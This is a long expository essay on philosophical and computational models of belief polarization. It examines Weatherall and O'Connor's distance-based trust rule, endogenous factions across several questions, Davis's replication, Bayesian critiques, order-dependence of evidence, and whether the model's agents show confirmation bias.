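When agents ignored the labels, the population still split into two camps, but chance determined who ended up in each. If enough agents were biased toward those with their own label, the camps formed along the labels instead. But when only half the agents were biased, even strongly, trust followed the labels while opinions barely did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the alignment between opinions and labels was .03 in these runs, compared with .60 when every agent had a milder bias. The unbiased agents kept opinion divided across the labels. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, everyone mistrusts the other group to the same degree, so the model can't show what happens when the degree of mistrust varies from person to person.

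Fazelpour and Rubin, in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, returned to agents who gather evidence on a bandit problem. They found that when agents trusted their own identity group more and communicated mostly within it, polarization between the groups could become entrenched and prevent the community from learning the truth. But networks in which agents mostly had ties to their own group were generally more successful than random ones, so the results don't simply favor more contact between groups. Limited communication had a similar benefit in Zollman's simulations.

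In the identity explanation, the groups exist from the beginning. To show that factions can form without existing groups, Weatherall and O'Connor needed to start with a community in which nobody had yet taken sides.

### Two or three beliefs that form together

In the next version, agents started with random credences on both questions and investigated them at the same time. When mistrust (m) was low, everyone usually learned the truth about both, though some communities agreed on the truth about one question and a falsehood about the other. As mistrust increased, more communities reached consensus on one question and divided on the other. When it was high, almost all communities polarized on both.

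Beliefs in these communities were also always more strongly correlated than in the baseline. Agents who start with similar beliefs listen to each other on both questions, so their beliefs on both move together. This brings their beliefs still closer to each other's and further from those of anyone whose beliefs have moved elsewhere. Weatherall and O'Connor call such factions endogenous because they arise from the process of inquiry itself. The agents begin with no shared ideology or group membership, and their beliefs on the two questions are connected only by whose evidence they accept.

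Weatherall and O'Connor then added a third question, so an agent's credences correspond to a point in a cube and the greatest possible distance between two agents is √3, or about 1.73. For each community, they averaged the absolute correlations across the three pairs of questions. The averages were again higher than the baseline. They were highest at intermediate values of m, since strong mistrust split communities in several directions at once. The difference from the baseline was dramatic at some values of m, but generally smaller than with two questions.

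Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the smaller difference partly to the number of ways in which agents can divide. Two questions allow four combinations of true and false beliefs, three allow eight, and ten would allow 1,024. Weatherall and O'Connor did not simulate more than three questions. People's real bundles of beliefs cover many more, so it is uncertain how much correlation this version of the trust rule would produce in them.

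### The effect on true beliefs

The share of true beliefs generally fell as mistrust (m) rose, whether agents had two questions or three. This was mainly because more communities polarized, and within those the group that was wrong grew until it included about half the agents on average. Consensus on a falsehood did not become much more common. With less mistrust, a polarized community usually had a majority who were right and a minority who stayed wrong. Weatherall and O'Connor note that even a small minority can matter a great deal, as vaccine skeptics do for public health, although such a community might be called less polarized.

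The one exception was that, in communities already split on one question, the share of true beliefs about the other rose slightly as m went from 0 to 1/√2. Permanent division is impossible in this range, so mistrust only slows learning. Weatherall and O'Connor think the slower learning probably explains the gain, since it makes a community less likely to give up on B too early, as Zollman's four medical researchers did.

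### Trusting people by their closest shared belief

When agents combine distances across questions, every disagreement lowers their trust in a source. Weatherall and O'Connor mention another possible rule, under which agents base their trust on the question where their beliefs are closest. Zoe and Sara differ by .75 on question two but by only .45 on question one, so Zoe would give Sara's evidence 46 percent weight on both questions. After the first report, Zoe would reach .54 on question one and start testing B.

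In this version, adding a question can only bring people closer. When m is 2, the chance that two agents with random credences can influence each other rises from 75 percent with one question to 94 percent with two and 98 percent with three. Under the Euclidean rule, that chance falls steeply as questions are added. Considering more questions could therefore help a community learn, because people who disagree about one thing would have more chances to agree on something else.

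The closest-belief rule is closer to what Axelrod assumed, since villages in his model can influence each other as long as they share at least one feature. He found that increasing the number of features reduced the number of separate cultural regions. Weatherall and O'Connor did not simulate the closest-belief rule, so the comparison with Axelrod is only suggestive. The rule might produce fewer factions, but with more tightly bundled beliefs. Agents who agree on one question would listen to each other on the rest, and would tend to end up agreeing on those too. Any lasting division would probably be between agents who disagreed about everything, like neighboring regions on Axelrod's grid.

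Which rule people follow is an empirical question. Both versions also assume that agents know each other's exact credences on every question, which is rarely true outside a simulation. In Fazelpour and Rubin's model, each agent has to infer who is like-minded by tracking how often others' choices match its own opinions.

### Davis's replication

Weatherall and O'Connor's paper did not seem to include any source code, so Zack Davis wrote a Python version for *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* (2020), published on the forum LessWrong. When agents trusted each other fully, they soon learned that B was better on every question. Davis then ran the model with 200 agents, three questions and m set to 2. B succeeded 51 percent of the time, and agents who favored it tried it 50 times in each of 20 rounds.

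Some of the agents reached the corner of the cube where all three beliefs are true. Others formed groups that were each wrong about at least one question. These groups were too far from the agents who knew the answer to trust their evidence. A plot of the run shows eight clusters, but Davis had told the clustering algorithm to look for eight, so their number isn't a finding.

Davis's listeners discount evidence by min(1, m × d). This is exactly the paper's rule without anti-updating, because the prior probability of the evidence cancels out of that rule, as shown earlier. Davis described leaving out the prior probability as a simplification of the original formula and expected it to make no difference to the general lesson. The code therefore independently implements one of the paper's two models.

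But it confirms only part of the result. The plot shows that agents following this rule separate into groups with different combinations of beliefs, but Davis did not calculate correlations or compare them with a baseline. The mistrust was also strong enough that one would expect many camps rather than two. Davis also disagreed with Weatherall and O'Connor about the lesson of the model, especially about whether its agents have good reason to distrust one another.

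## Is it reasonable to judge a source by whether it agrees with you?

O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that the trust rule is justifiable, not that it is rational for an individual to follow it. In the later paper, Weatherall and O'Connor call the rule defensible, and Davis asked what that meant. The answer matters because, if the rule is simply an error, the simulations show that people who judge sources badly can end up divided, which is much less surprising than a division among people who judge them well.

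### The argument for the rule

The case that Weatherall and O'Connor make has four steps:

1. Nobody can directly observe how reliable a source is, so people have to rely on indirect signs.
2. One such sign is how often the source has been right in the past.
3. To tell whether a source was right you need some idea of the truth, and your own beliefs are your best guide to it.
4. So if a source's beliefs differ from yours, that is evidence that the source is unreliable.

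O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of an Uncle Matt who says he has documents proving that Hillary Clinton personally had 46 journalists killed. If you know he also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have good reason to take his documents less seriously. They add that a scientist who accepted evidence without considering its source might even be irresponsible.

Weatherall and O'Connor cite the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Philip Kitcher in support, but Goldman supports only part of their argument. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He agrees that the novice needs indirect evidence, and thinks that track records may be the best kind. But Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to judge the experts by, so he has to wait for facts that anyone can check. An ordinary person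 in 2000 could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows the subject.

A novice can also consider how well each expert answers the other's arguments, what other experts think, what credentials each has, and whether either has a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The novice can use all of this evidence without having a view on the disputed question.

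Kitcher was writing about scientists, who do have informed opinions about their field. As Goldman explains, Kitcher describes two ways they judge one another. In *direct calibration*, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In *indirect calibration*, she relies on the opinions of other scientists, whom she has already judged by direct calibration. People who know the subject therefore have more reason to infer that someone who disagrees with them is unreliable. The agents in the simulations start with random credences, so their first opinions are no better than guesses, yet they discount one another's evidence from the first round. At that point they are more like Goldman's novices than Kitcher's scientists.

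### What a Bayesian would do

We can use Bayes' rule to check whether disagreement is evidence that a source is unreliable. Suppose Jill's credence in some claim p is .9. She thinks Ian is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or guessing at random. Ian says that p is false. If he is reliable, the chance that he would say this is .9 × .1 (p is true and he is wrong) plus .1 × .9 (p is false and he is right), or .18. If he is guessing, the chance is .5. Her credence that he is reliable therefore falls from .5 to .09/(.09 + .25), or about .26. To this extent, the argument for judging a source by whether it agrees with you is correct.

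But Jill's credence in p should fall too. Averaged over the two kinds of source that Ian might be, the chance that he would deny p is .3 if p is true and .7 if it is false. Her odds should therefore drop from 9 to 9 × .3/.7, or about 3.9, which is a credence of .79. An ideal Bayesian would lower both her trust in Ian and her credence in p, while someone who follows the trust rule would only trust Ian less and discount his evidence.

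The drop in Jill's trust also depends on how confident she was in p. If her credence had been .5, she would have expected a reliable Ian to deny p half the time, just as a guessing Ian would, so she would have learned nothing about his reliability from his denial. The trust rule, by contrast, depends only on the distance between two agents' credences. With m at 2, an agent at .5 gives evidence from someone at .99 a weight of only 2 percent, even though she has no opinion of her own to judge him by.

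The difference is greatest when several people disagree with Jill. The table shows what happens if up to four people deny p, each as likely as Ian to be reliable and judging independently of the others.

| People who deny p | Jill's credence in p | Her credence that any one of them is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .50 |
| 1 | .79 | .26 |
| 2 | .62 | .35 |
| 3 | .41 | .45 |
| 4 | .23 | .53 |

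Jill distrusts a single dissenter, but when four dissenters corroborate one another, she ends up trusting each of them slightly more than she did at the start. Under the trust rule, she would discount each of the four as heavily as a single dissenter. If their beliefs were far enough from hers, a hundred dissenters would have no more effect on her than one.

These figures assume that the dissenters are independent. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. Two independent sources who are each right 90 percent of the time favor a claim by 81 to 1, but one such source and a blind follower favor it by only 9 to 1. Jill could dismiss a large group if she had reason to think that its members were copying each other. Likewise, if she chose her trusted colleagues because they agreed with her, their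 support gives her little reason to be more confident.

### Bayesian agents who learn whom to trust

*Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) describes Laputa, a computer model by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson in which agents try to find out whether a single claim p is true. They can consult a private outside source and send each other messages, which consist only of "p" or "not-p". An agent's trust in a source is a probability distribution over how often it is right, from never to always. After each message, she uses Bayes' rule to update both this distribution and her credence in p.

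If t is the average of the distribution, a message that p is true multiplies the agent's odds on p by t/(1 − t). The example of Jill and Ian works the same way, with t at .7. But in Laputa t can also be below .5, which means the agent thinks the source is wrong more often than right and takes its message as evidence for the opposite. Her trust in a source rises when it says something she already thought likely, and falls when it says something she thought unlikely.

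In *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) used Laputa to simulate groups of 50 agents, varying the agents' initial opinions and how much they trusted each other and their own inquiries. All 285 kinds of group polarized to some degree, most to the maximum. The groups still polarized when agents could not update their trust, though more slowly.

Pallavicini and colleagues concluded that Bayesian agents are not fully rational because they cannot respond to *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about the quality of one's own thinking. They argue that if someone you regard as an equal disagrees with you, you should lose some trust in your own inquiries as well.

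In a variation on the earlier example, Jill had no opinion about p, then looked into it and concluded that it was true. She thinks she is as likely as Ian to be a mere guesser. When Ian reaches the opposite conclusion, her credence that he is reliable falls from .5 to about .40, her credence that she is reliable falls by the same amount, and her credence in p returns to .5. These changes all follow from Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian can respond to higher-order evidence as long as she has credences about her own reliability. The fault, if there is one, seems to be in how Laputa's agents treat disagreement, not in Bayesian reasoning itself.

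Olsson replied that the proposed remedy would not prevent polarization. In some of his simulations, agents only talked to each other and made no inquiries. Those groups could polarize too, and losing trust in one's own inquiries makes no difference to an agent who makes none. He also pointed out that Pallavicini and colleagues had not specified an exact rule or tested one.

His own explanation is that agents judge a message by whether they expected it, and allow for the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. In his example, Mary's credence in p is .75 and John's is .25, and both hear the same source repeatedly say that p is true. Each starts with t at .5, so the first message changes neither credence. But Mary expected it and John did not, so her t rises to about .51 and his falls to about .49. The second message then moves her toward p and him away from it. After twenty rounds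 they are nearly certain of opposite answers.

This could not happen if John believed that the source was at worst guessing, as Jill believes of Ian. His t could then never fall below .5, and no message that p is true could move him away from p. So the dispute over whether John is reasonable is largely about whether he has grounds to think the source might be worse than chance. Olsson's reply also doesn't fully answer the higher-order objection, because Mary and John never hear each other's opinions and so never have to ask whether their own starting points were any good.

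Olsson also argues that a group can benefit from a process that polarizes it. If p is true, and John starts with a credence of .1 in p and Mary with .75, their average credence rises from .425 to about .5 as they move to opposite extremes. But this happens because Mary's credence rises more than John's falls, and John, who was already badly wrong, ends up further from the truth.

Olsson's earlier simulations are more useful for judging the trust rule. When agents made no inquiries, trusted each other and told the truth, nearly all of them became certain of p. Groups polarized when agents trusted people who gave false reports or distrusted people who told the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents also distrust people whose reports are honest.

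### Trust that does not match trustworthiness

Davis's *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* makes this mismatch its main objection to the trust rule. Davis argued that ignoring people because of their beliefs is reasonable only if we assume they produce systematically misleading evidence, which they don't in the model. Weatherall and O'Connor conclude that a strategy which is defensible for an individual does harm when a whole community adopts it, whereas Davis thought the agents simply get the wrong answer because they misjudge one another.

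A footnote by O'Connor and Weatherall makes it possible to work out how badly. They point out that Jill could treat the fact that Ian reported a result as evidence in its own right, and use Bayes' rule to decide how likely it is that he really got it. Their formulas for trust then correspond to assumptions about how honest or careful he is. In the version without anti-updating, she must think him more likely to report the result if he got it than if he did not, by a ratio of

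1 + (1 − w)/(w × P(E))

As before, w is the discount she applies, and P(E) is the credence she had in the result before he reported it. If w is .5 and P(E) is .2, the ratio is 6. If w is 1, the ratio is 1, which means she thinks he would be just as likely to report seven successes in ten whether or not he had seen them. With m at 2, she thinks this of everyone whose credence is .5 or more away from hers. When agents anti-update, the ratio is below 1, and she thinks he is more likely to report the result if he didn't get it than if he did. Only the anti-updating version requires her to think that his evidence is systematically misleading, since in the other version she need only think it worthless.

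Either is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of opinion. The argument for the rule gives Jill a reason to doubt Ian's conclusions, but she discounts his data, and people who reason badly can still count accurately. She needs another reason to think that people with false beliefs also run or report their trials badly. Uncle Matt is a persuasive example because someone who believes in auras may well have low standards for documents too. The agents in the simulations have no such reason, because their initial differences of opinion are random and unrelated to how they collect data.

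Commenters on Davis's post replied that trustworthiness is hard to observe. One suggested that if people tend to misreport evidence in favor of what they already believe, the trust rule might work better than believing everyone, and that a community might sometimes have to choose between factions and naivety. Davis's objection can still hold. Mistrusting honest people may be excusable if you can't tell that they are honest, but the mistrust is still misplaced, and it is still what divides the community.

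### When some sources deceive

O'Connor and Weatherall give the Tobacco Industry Research Committee as an example of a source that deserves mistrust. The heads of major tobacco firms set it up in 1954, supposedly to investigate the health effects of smoking. It selectively shared misleading results, and people who received them had little way to distinguish the committee from any other source.

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modeled a source of this kind in 2015. As O'Connor and Weatherall describe it, one biased agent in a network of scientists tests only the worse action, with an artificially inflated success rate. This agent tends to damage the community's beliefs, but does less harm if scientists can give less weight to sources whose results look improbable to them. Weatherall and O'Connor cite this work and a model of industrial propaganda they built with Bruner as evidence that mistrust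 can protect a community when some of its sources deceive.

Unlike agents who follow the trust rule, the scientists in Holman and Bruner's model compare a source's *results*, not its opinions, with their own credences. An honest skeptic who reports a typical result would lose none of their trust. However, scientists whom the biased agent has already influenced find its later results plausible, and the community can still divide.

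The trust rule would protect people from a propagandist if they are already confident of the truth, but it would leave those most likely to be misled exposed. Suppose B is in fact better, and a propagandist professes a credence of .05 that it is and reports only bad results for B. With m at 2, someone with a credence of .9 ignores these reports completely, but someone with a credence of .3 gives them a weight of 50 percent.

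O'Connor and Weatherall suggest mistrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs, statistically, from most other sources' evidence, a heuristic that is less harmful but harder to apply. In their model, all the agents who test B draw results from the same distribution, so nobody would stand out for long and there would be little mistrust. The heuristic would work less well if most sources shared a bias or copied one another, for the reasons Goldman gives.

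Another alternative is to learn from experience who tends to be right. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model by Jeffrey Barrett and colleagues in which agents did this and generally formed better beliefs. But Huang's *Track Records* found that it can backfire. In Huang's model, agents estimate how often a coin lands heads, some reason more accurately than others, and everyone can see how good everyone else's past predictions were. When agents adopted the opinions of those with the best records, the community became less accurate than when agents relied only on their own evidence, and an agent's standing became a poorer guide to its accuracy. The community had settled too early on the opinions of a few agents. Huang's agents share opinions instead of evidence, so the result may not apply to a community that shares its data. But it shows that a method of choosing sources can be sensible for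 each person and bad for the group, even when nobody judges a source by agreement.

### From vaccines to farming

Weatherall and O'Connor's explanation of factions also requires people who disagree about vaccines to discount each other's evidence about genetically modified crops.

Suppose Ian has denied p, a claim about vaccines, and Jill's credence in his reliability has fallen to .26. He now makes a claim about farming, on which she has no opinion. Before their disagreement, his word would have raised her credence in the claim from .5 to .7. If she thinks people are either reliable about both subjects or guessing about both, her credence now rises only to .61. If she thinks reliability in one field is unrelated to reliability in the other, it still rises to .7. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the two go together, it rises to .68.

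So disagreement with someone about vaccines can lower trust in what they say about farming, by an amount that depends on how far competence in one subject carries over to the other. It plausibly carries over to some extent, since a person who misreads vaccine studies because they don't understand statistics well would probably misread crop studies too. But agents who follow the Euclidean rule behave as if competence carried over completely, because a disagreement about vaccines reduces their trust in evidence about farming exactly as much as an equal disagreement about farming would.

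The philosopher Adam Elga discusses a similar case in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), where he defends the *equal weight view*. On this view, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have given beforehand to being right in such a disagreement. "Beforehand" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the other person's. If you would have thought the two of you equally likely to be right, you should think so now.

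Elga argues that any other policy would let you manufacture evidence of your own superiority. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, each say which horse won in a long series of races, and nobody tells you the results. If you were 70 percent confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would be practically certain that you had the better record, even though you had learned only that your answers differed. Agents who follow the trust rule do something very similar when they lose trust in each other merely by comparing credences.

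David Christensen has defended the principle behind this view, usually called the independence principle. Under this principle, when you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to revise your own, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own answer. Jill can still treat some people as less reliable than herself if she has independent grounds for doing so. If she has such grounds for thinking she is right about claims of this kind 90 percent of the time, and Ian on average 70 percent, her credence should be .79 after he disagrees, as calculated earlier. If she had known that Ian was also right 90 percent of the time, it should be .5.

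It also doesn't prevent her from dismissing an absurd answer. Elga discusses an example of Christensen's in which two friends work out the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Even before doing the arithmetic, the first friend would have said that if the other's answer struck her as insane, it was probably wrong.

The independence principle is easier to reconcile with mistrust across subjects than with mistrust over a single question. Jill may not use her reasoning about farming to dismiss Ian's opinion about farming, but nothing so far prevents her from using her opinion about vaccines. Elga himself allows this for related questions. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Even setting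 aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is probably wrong about it, because she thinks Beth has been wrong about so many related questions. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion equal weight. Elga adds that if Beth has been wrong often enough, Ann should become *more* confident when Beth disagrees, which resembles anti-updating. He concludes that the people we count as equals on controversial questions tend to be those who already share our views.

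This is hard to reconcile with Elga's argument about the races. Ann's only reason for thinking that Beth was wrong about souls and rights is that Beth disagreed with her. If Ann had considered Beth an equal when they first discussed souls, the equal weight view would have required her to think Beth as likely to be right as she was. The same would have been true of the next question, and she would never have built up a record of Beth's mistakes. Elga's answer is that real controversies are too entangled for Ann to have had an independent view of Beth's abilities. But if so, she also has no independent reason to think that Beth is the worse judge, and Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way.

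One could reject the independence principle. If Ann has reasoned well and Beth badly, it seems wasteful to make Ann ignore that. And if the principle covered every question on which two people disagree, a doctor might have to set aside most of medicine before judging whether someone was a quack, leaving little to judge by. On this view, people who have in fact reasoned well may use their conclusions to judge others. That would justify a doctor's distrust of a quack but not the quack's distrust of the doctor, whereas the trust rule treats both the same way.

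The agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model cannot use Elga's defense of Ann. Their two questions are unrelated by design, so each is like the arithmetic and the horse races, where people can assess one another without first settling a cluster of other disputes. The agents have no evidence that someone who is competent on one question is more likely to be competent on the other. Real people who disagree about vaccines may have better grounds for mistrusting each other about farming, but those grounds would have to come from something the model leaves out.

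## Are the agents rational, and are they free of bias?

In the introduction to their paper on factions, Weatherall and O'Connor describe the agents as "highly rational". They also say that the agents do not give in to cognitive biases, motivated reasoning or social pressure. These are separate claims, because someone can avoid all three and still reason badly, for example by misremembering a formula.

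### Three standards of rationality

The strictest standard of rationality in this literature is that agents be ideal Bayesians. A less demanding standard is that they follow a defensible heuristic, a rule of thumb that people have good reason to use even though it sometimes misleads them. The least demanding is honesty, which requires only that agents want to know the truth and report their results accurately.

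The agents in these models are honest, and they apply Bayes' rule to their own results. For everyone else's results they use Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't specify how far to believe a report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* calls this "a sort of loose end" that is left to the user. O'Connor and Weatherall use the trust rule to decide how far agents believe a report, so whether their agents are also rational and free of bias depends largely on that rule.

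O'Connor and Weatherall vary in how they describe the agents. The conclusion of the paper on factions calls them "(semi) rational", and UC Irvine's *Polarization and Factionization in Science* (2019), the abstract of a talk by Weatherall, calls them "semi-rational truth-seekers". In their first paper, O'Connor and Weatherall called the trust rule only justifiable and were reluctant to label it rational "with a capital 'R'". Weatherall's 2025 slides state that "even ideal agents can polarize", but "ideal" there seems to mean that the agents are good at testing the world and never mislead each other. Most of these passages fit a standard of rationality that requires only a defensible heuristic. "Highly rational" suggests a stricter standard, and there is a good argument that the agents don't meet it.

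### Why the order of reports matters

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has objected that the agents' final beliefs depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. Suppose a listener and two sources all have a credence of .6 that B is better, and m is 2. B succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. Each source tries B once, and one reports a success while the other reports a failure. These results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they should cancel out. The table shows what happens to the listener if the sources' credences stay at .6.

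| | Success first | Failure first |
|---|---|---|
| Credence at the start | .600 | .600 |
| After one report | .692 | .500 |
| Discount on the other report | 18% | 20% |
| After both reports | .617 | .580 |
| A strict Bayesian after both reports | .600 | .600 |

The listener initially agrees exactly with both sources, so she fully trusts whichever speaks first. That first report moves her beliefs away from those of the other source, so she discounts that source's evidence. The result she hears first therefore has more influence.

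The difference here is small, but the order in which someone hears reports can also determine whether he ever investigates B. Suppose a skeptic at .35 is about to hear from a neutral researcher at .6, who had six successes in ten, and a believer at .85, who had seven. If the believer speaks first, the skeptic ignores her because their beliefs are .5 apart. The neutral researcher then moves him to .45, and he keeps choosing A. If the neutral researcher speaks first, the skeptic is already at .45 when he hears from the believer. He gives her report a weight of 20 percent, which moves him to .52, and he starts testing B. A strict Bayesian would reach .86 in either case.

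Philosophers call this principle the commutativity of evidence. As the philosopher Georgi Gardiner puts it, the order in which someone acquires evidence "should not influence what it is reasonable to believe" on the basis of it. Gardiner argues that splitting the difference, a common response to disagreement, also violates this principle. Suppose someone with a credence of .4 splits the difference with each person she meets. If she meets someone at .8 and then someone at .2, she goes to .6 and back to .4. If she meets them in the opposite order, she goes to .3 and then .55. So the trust rule shares this fault with views that some philosophers have defended.

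Weisberg argues that in every model of this broad kind, the order in which agents hear reports must affect their beliefs. For a division to last, skeptics must at some point stop listening to believers altogether, and whether a skeptic has reached that point when a report arrives depends on what he heard before it. Milder mistrust doesn't solve the problem, since the listener in the table never ignores anyone and is still affected by order.

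His argument assumes that trust changes as beliefs change. Agents could instead fix at the outset how much each source's reports should count. The order of the reports would then not have to matter, but the agents would also lose the feedback between disagreement and mistrust, which O'Connor and Weatherall's explanation largely depends on.

Weisberg thinks real people quite plausibly behave like these agents much of the time. If they do, the model may describe real but irrational behavior, and it would explain actual factions better than it explains how rational people could form them.

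### Does a Bayesian version of the rule avoid the problem?

The footnote discussed earlier gives O'Connor and Weatherall a possible defense. In it, Jill applies Bayes' rule to the fact that Ian reported a result, so the trust rule corresponds to a set of beliefs about how he reports.

In the version without anti-updating, those beliefs are fairly simple. Jill must think that Ian reports his real result with probability 1 − w, where w is her discount, and otherwise makes one up. She must also think that he makes up each possible result exactly as often as she would expect it to occur. An invented report is then no evidence about B, so by Bayes' rule she moves 1 − w of the way to the credence she would have if she trusted him fully, which is the same update the trust rule gives.

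So an ideal Bayesian could respond to any single report as these agents do. Their responses to a sequence of reports are harder to reconcile with Bayesian reasoning. In the table, if the listener hears the failure first, she is certain that it happened. If she hears the success first, she thinks there is an 18 percent chance that the source reporting the failure invented it. That source has the same credence and the same result in both cases. For both reactions to follow from one set of prior beliefs, she would have to think that his honesty depends on what someone else has just told her.

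In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) discuss two theorems that make this more precise. Both concern the *Bayes factor*, the number by which an update multiplies the odds of the evidence in question. Hartry Field described a form of Jeffrey updating in which each experience has a fixed Bayes factor, and proved in 1978 that the order of such updates makes no difference. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, apart from some special cases, order does make a difference unless each update has the same Bayes factor in either order.

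Under the trust rule, the Bayes factor is the ratio given earlier, 1 + (1 − w)/(w × P(E)). It depends on how far Jill is from Ian and on how likely she already thought his result was. Other people's reports can change both, so the order of reports still matters in the Bayesian version of the rule. Even a fixed discount wouldn't remove the order dependence completely. If the listener in the table discounted both reports by 20 percent regardless of distance, she would end at .598 after hearing the success first and .599 after hearing the failure first, because the probability she gives to someone inventing a particular result would still change with her expectations.

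She could be an ideal Bayesian without fully trusting anyone. Suppose she thought there was a 20 percent chance that each source had tossed a fair coin and reported heads as a success. A reported success would then multiply her odds on B by .58/.42, and a reported failure would multiply them by .42/.58. After one of each, in either order, she would be back at exactly .6.

An ideal Bayesian can also change her mind about a source, but when she does, she reconsiders what that source told her before. Jill did this in the earlier example, when several people denied her claim. Agents who follow the trust rule never reconsider a report they have discounted.

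The order in which you receive opinions can be relevant. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if you consult her first, but is so insulted if you consult a rival first that she adopts wild views. The order is then evidence about how reliable her opinion is. In the simulations, every result of testing B comes from the same distribution, whoever reports it and whenever, so the order is not evidence of anything. The agents therefore do not meet the Bayesian standard, though agents in some other models meet it and still divide.

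### Is the trust rule a form of confirmation bias?

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2026) describes confirmation bias as a tendency to seek out, engage with and trust information that confirms one's existing beliefs, and to resist information that disconfirms them. In the paper's bandit model, agents respond to the content of a report, regardless of who made it. Each agent calculates how probable the reported result is given its current beliefs, and the less probable the result, the more likely the agent is to reject it. At one setting, an agent that gave a result a probability of .1 has a 32 percent chance of accepting it.

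The trust rule instead discounts a report according to how far apart the two agents' beliefs are, regardless of what the report says. With m at 2, a skeptic at .3 moves 40 percent of the way to a full update on a report from someone at .6, whether that person had seven successes or three. O'Connor and Weatherall rely on this distinction when they deny that their agents have confirmation bias, and by this definition they are right. The distinction also holds when agents anti-update. If a skeptic becomes more skeptical on hearing good news about B from someone he deeply mistrusts, he would become less skeptical on hearing bad news from the same person, and someone protecting a belief would not react that way.

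In practice, though, a report's source and content are closely connected in the model. Only agents who favor B test it, and B is better. If it succeeds 60 percent of the time, a batch of ten trials has more successes than failures 63 percent of the time and more failures than successes only 17 percent of the time. So, leaving ties aside, about four in five of the believers' reports that a skeptic discounts contradict him. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that agents with false beliefs ignore exactly the people whose evidence would correct them.

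An observer might well conclude that such a skeptic had confirmation bias. To tell the difference, the observer would have to see how he reacted to good results for B from a fellow skeptic. An agent who follows the trust rule would accept them, while an agent with confirmation bias would resist them. But skeptics in the model never produce such results, because they don't test B.

The rule resembles confirmation bias only in skeptics. With m at 2, a confident believer at .99 gives only 4 percent weight to results from someone at .51. Most of those results favor B, so she is mainly discounting evidence that she is right. This does her little harm, since she already has the true belief and keeps learning from her own tests.

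Discounting by content can have similar effects on a group. Gabriel and O'Connor found that moderate confirmation bias made groups slower to agree but more likely to agree on the truth, because agents kept testing both options longer. In an earlier version of their model, agents always rejected sufficiently improbable results, and some groups stayed permanently divided. A lasting division could therefore come from either kind of discounting.

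### Bias in a broader sense

O'Connor and Weatherall think it is more justifiable to discount evidence based on its source than on its content. But an ideal Bayesian takes both into account, as Jill did when she lost trust in Ian because he denied something she thought probable. An agent who ignores content avoids one kind of bias but also ignores relevant information.

Henderson and Gebharter argue in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that calling a way of handling evidence biased requires a standard for what is unbiased, and they use Bayesian updating as that standard. Bayes' rule itself requires people's prior opinions to affect how they respond to evidence, so this influence is not wrong in itself, but it can be too strong or of the wrong kind. Psychologists call it *biased assimilation* when someone's prior views distort how they process evidence.

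By this standard, the trust rule is arguably biased. An agent's opinion of B already affects its posterior through Bayes' rule. Under the trust rule, that opinion also determines how much each report counts, even though the agent has no independent evidence that people with other opinions collect worse data. In the Bayesian models that Henderson and Gebharter studied, two people with different opinions of a hypothesis moved in opposite directions on the same evidence only if they also differed about how reliable the sources were. Under the trust rule, agents trust the same source to different degrees just because their opinions of B differ.

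It is much harder to show that someone is being irrational outside a model. Gabriel and O'Connor give the example of a person who resists data on vaccine safety because they have good reason not to trust the medical establishment. Gabriel and O'Connor can be sure that the stubborn agents in their model are irrational because they control everything in it, including the quality of the data. But the data in O'Connor and Weatherall's model are equally good. If good data make it irrational to reject honest results for being surprising, it is hard to see why it would be rational to reject them because of who reported them. One could reply that the agents don't know the data are good, but that would excuse both kinds of agent.

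The agents do not have confirmation bias as psychologists usually define it. But the claim that they have no cognitive biases is much more doubtful if "bias" means any systematic departure from Bayesian updating that gives prior beliefs too much influence.

### Motivated reasoning and social pressure

Motivated reasoning is reasoning driven by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. It overlaps with confirmation bias, which O'Connor and Weatherall treat as an example of it. But a person can favor evidence for what they already believe without wanting it to be true, as when a patient dismisses a reassuring test result because she is convinced she is ill.

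The agents would need a stake in one answer to reason in this way, and they have none. A success is worth the same to them whichever action produced it, so a skeptic who found out that B was better would only gain. None of them has built a career on A or sells it, and none would lose anything by admitting a mistake.

Social pressure requires a reward for agreeing with other people or a penalty for disagreeing. The agents receive neither, and they influence one another only through the evidence they report. This is also reflected in the version without anti-updating, where the skeptics' credences stay scattered. Pressure to agree with one another would probably move their credences closer together.

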